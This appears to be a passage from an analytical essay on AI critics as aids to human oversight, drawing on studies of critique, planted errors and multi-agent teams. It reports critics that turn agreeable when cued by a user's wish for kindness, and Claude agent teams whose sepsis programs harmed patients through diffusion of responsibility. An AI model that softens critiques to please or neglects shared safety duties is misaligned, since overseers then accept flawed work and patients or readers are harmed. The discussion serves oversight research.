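If a critic objects to flawed and sound work at the same rate, its silence doesn't help an overseer tell them apart. Suppose 30% of trials are flawed, and a critic makes the same objection to 70% of all trials regardless of their content. Of the trials it doesn't object to, 30% will still be flawed. A harsh but generic critic therefore gives an overseer no more information than one that always approves.

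Real critics are seldom this bad. In Liang and colleagues' experiment, a note about a user's earlier request for kindness raised the share of mathematical errors that Claude Sonnet 4.6 missed from 22.0% to 29.3%. Suppose the same rates applied to whole works, 30% of the works were flawed, and the critic still objected to 10% of the sound ones. The chance that a work was flawed when the critic didn't object would then rise from 9.5% to 12.2%. That increase matters, but it is much smaller than the difference between 12.5% and 30%. Mistaking the second critic for the first also does less damage when fewer works are flawed. If only 5% are, a work that draws no objection has a 1.7% chance of being flawed with the first critic and a 5% chance with the second.

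### How overseers read silence

To test premise 4 directly, researchers would show overseers flawed works with critiques that omit the flaw, tell them little about the critic, and ask how likely each work is to be sound. The experiments closest to this test suggest that people become too confident. In Saunders and colleagues' study, people who saw no critiques found fewer flaws in the model's summaries, and rated them higher, than people who saw critiques. But a critic that finds nothing serious might reassure people more than having no critic.

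In a second experiment, Recchia and colleagues had 106 freelancers check GPT-4's answers to 48 questions over several weeks, with about 20 minutes of online research for each question. GPT-4 was right 75% of the time. After the research, participants were more confident in its answers, even when those answers were wrong. When they found no problem, they may have taken that as confirmation that the answer was right. An overseer might do the same when a critique identifies no problems.

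Half of the participants also received a list of questions, written by GPT-4, to help them research GPT-4's answer. This group was right 73% of the time and the other group 74%, a difference that could be due to chance. When GPT-4's answer was wrong, experts thought that at least one of the six or so questions on each list would probably point a non-expert in the right direction, but often fewer than half would. For example, the list for one Lojban translation included questions about the meaning of the key verb and whether any idioms might affect the sentence. A useful question may not help an overseer much if they can't tell it apart from routine ones.

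Overseers can protect themselves by checking how their critic behaves. The first critic in the example objects to 28% of works, so it would approve ten in a row less than 4% of the time, and an overseer who sees that many straight approvals should be suspicious. This check wouldn't expose a critic that objects to 28% of works at random, but planting errors would. Given three works with serious planted errors, the first critic would miss the errors in all three only 2.7% of the time (0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3), while a critic that always approves would miss them every time. The test has to resemble the real work, including any sign of what the reader hopes to hear, because an agreeable critic may do well only when that sign is absent.

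### Discounting generic comments

One objection to the argument is that experienced overseers recognize and ignore generic comments. A journal editor who has read "more detail on methods would strengthen it" hundreds of times won't treat it as an endorsement, so premise 4 would be false for that editor.

In the example, an overseer who gives the second critic no weight will correctly put the chance of a flaw at 30%, but still won't know which 300 works are flawed. The overseer can then accept all the works, reject them all or run another check. Weak critique wouldn't mislead this overseer, but it also wouldn't help them find the flawed works.

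A generic comment is also easier to ignore than an unjustified specific one. Critic F, who praises the trial's authors for counting only the patients who finished, refers to the right sentence and gives a reason. Under the expert-style prompt, Gemma gave far more reasons in its reviews but criticized much the same things. Either kind of critique could fool an overseer who has learned to discount vague comments. The contractors who deleted CriticGPT's comments could do better because they could test the code, but an overseer for whom premise 1 is true has no such test.

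### Adding more critics

Another objection is that overseers needn't depend on one critic. Pooling critics raised detection rates in the planted-error studies by Nguyen and colleagues and by Litvak. In the example, suppose two critics each object to 70% of flawed works and 10% of sound ones, and their mistakes are independent. Both will be silent on 27 of the 300 flawed works and 567 of the 700 sound ones, so the chance of a flaw when both are silent falls to 27/594, or 4.5%. But the overseer gets more false alarms, since at least one critic objects to 133 sound works, compared with 70 for a single critic.

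But if the two critics always miss the same flaws and raise the same false alarms, the second adds nothing and the chance stays at 12.5%. An overseer who assumed they were independent would again underestimate the risk by more than half. Critics built on similar models are likely to fall somewhere between these two cases. All the systems in Litvak's study missed the same seven omissions, so agreement between critics is no reassurance about some flaws.

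A different problem arises when the people or AI agents doing the work are also its critics. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single Claude agents with teams of nine. In one task, the agents built a program to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program had to catch at least 95% of cases for an average of no more than $1,000 per patient. No program could meet both requirements, so the agents had to choose between safety and cost. In the teams, a manager agent divided the job among eight coders.

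The teams' programs caught fewer cases than programs written by single agents using the same model. The average difference was about 59 percentage points for Claude Mythos Preview and 36 for Opus 4.7, but only about 1 for Sonnet 4.6. The researchers then required a reviewer to approve each coder's part before it counted as finished. They tried separate reviewers, coders reviewing one another, and review by the manager, each with and without instructions to test whether the whole program was safe. None of these arrangements reliably closed the gap on this task or on a second one, in which agents built a program to recommend news articles.

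In the most reliable remedy, the manager wrote down the safety requirements before dividing the work, and one coder became responsible for the safety of the whole program, with authority to change any file. Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the gap to diffusion of responsibility, in which each agent leaves a shared problem to the others. Teams were less likely than single agents to test the complete program, to notice that it would harm patients, and to try to fix the harm once they noticed it. On the sepsis task, these three differences statistically accounted for 84% of the gap between teams and single agents. The link was weaker for the news recommender.

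This study is only indirect evidence about critique. The researchers judged the reviews by how safe the finished programs were, so the results don't establish whether the reviews were vague, wrong or ignored. All the agents were Claude models, and none was a human overseer reading independent critiques. But even the safety-focused reviews failed, which is a reason not to assume that enough critics will catch a problem nobody is responsible for. An editor with five reviews might make one reviewer responsible for checking whether the conclusion follows from the data.

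### Specific but false critique

A confident, specific and false criticism might do more harm than the generic and agreeable critique blamed in the argument. An editor can ignore critic A but might send critic C's false correction to the authors.

Jain and colleagues provide the best evidence for this objection. They took the 280 sentences on which their AI system was least confident and showed different groups of people different parts of its output. When the system's verdict was right, unassisted people were right 71.3% of the time, while people who saw its verdict, reasoning and evidence were right 84% to 86% of the time. When the verdict was wrong, unassisted people were right 61.5% of the time, and people who saw all three did significantly worse. The gains and losses roughly canceled out, so seeing all three didn't significantly improve accuracy overall.

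Showing only the system's search results and selected quotations worked better. People were right 79.3% of the time when the system was right and 64.0% when it was wrong, so the evidence helped in the first case and did no measurable harm in the second. In a later round, when people from the same pool had more practice, the evidence no longer made a significant difference, and showing the full output with a confidence score made them less accurate than when they worked alone.

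Yang, Chen and colleagues unintentionally show how convincing a false critique can be when they contrast a shallow critique with a deliberate one by the critic they trained. The problem is to find four consecutive positive even integers whose sum is a perfect square. The solution lets *x* be the smallest integer, so 4*x* + 12 = *y*², and states that *y* − 2 and *y* + 2 must both be divisible by 4. The shallow critic accepts this step in a few lines. The trained critic works through it at length, wrongly concludes that *y* only has to be even, and rejects the step.

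But the statement the long critique rejects is true. Since *y* is even, it equals 2*k* for some integer *k*, which makes *x* equal to *k*² − 3. The problem requires *x* to be even, so *k* must be odd. Then *y* is twice an odd number, so *y* − 2 and *y* + 2 are both multiples of 4. For example, 6 + 8 + 10 + 12 = 36, so *y* is 6, and *y* − 2 and *y* + 2 are 4 and 8. The critique overlooks the requirement that *x* is even. It could fairly have criticized the solution for not proving its statement.

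The trained critic did better than the others on several sets of labeled errors, so this one mistake doesn't mean its critiques are generally worse. But anyone choosing between the two by how carefully they seem to reason would choose the wrong one, as the researchers did.

False criticism leads overseers to reject sound work or authors to damage it, while missing criticism leads overseers to accept flawed work, so evidence that one is harmful doesn't make the other safe. Which is worse depends on the stakes. A wrongly rejected paper can go to another journal, but approving an ineffective drug may harm patients. A specific criticism gives the overseer something to check. An editor can find out that C is wrong by doing one division, while A offers no clue that 40 patients are missing. This advantage disappears when the overseer can't follow the reasoning, as with much advanced mathematics.

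Wang and colleagues propose that someone other than the critic check whether an important criticism is clear and well supported before it can influence a decision. They also propose that critics not turn their own critiques into recommendations to accept or reject. The first proposal could catch a false criticism like C's, but it would do less about omissions, because the checker sees only what the critic included.

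### A correct verdict without reasons

If an AI system's verdicts are right often enough, an overseer who only has to accept or reject the work might be able to rely on them even when the reasons are vague or missing.

This is a strong objection when someone has measured how accurate the verdicts are. Jain and colleagues ran their AI system up to 50 times on each sentence and used the agreement between runs as its confidence. They accepted its verdict whenever confidence was above 62%, so nobody needed to read a critique for about 85% of the sentences. People decided the rest by majority vote. This combination was right 89.3% of the time, compared with 87.7% for the AI alone. When the people also saw the AI's search results and evidence, it reached 91.3%.

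The method worked because the researchers could compare the verdicts with reliable answers, so they knew that low confidence meant lower accuracy. Such answers are scarce for the works that overseers most need help with, and Wang and colleagues would say that none exist for a paper's novelty or significance at the time of the decision. Without them, a bare verdict is hard to trust, but reasons at least give the overseer something to examine. An editor who rejects a paper also owes its authors an explanation.

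Saunders and colleagues' results suggest that a model's verdict can be useful even when its critique is available, because the model may detect flaws that it doesn't explain. If a model rates a paper as probably flawed but its critique lists only typos, the paper would deserve another look. The AAAI-26 reviews contained no scores or recommendations, so committee members couldn't compare verdicts with critiques.

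Showing reviewers the verdict could have made them rely on it too heavily, as some people did in Jain and colleagues' experiments. A conference could instead hide the verdicts from reviewers and use any mismatch only to decide which papers get an additional human review. To test this, organizers could plant serious errors in some papers, give extra reviews to the mismatched papers and to an equal number chosen at random, and compare how many of the planted errors each set of reviews catches.
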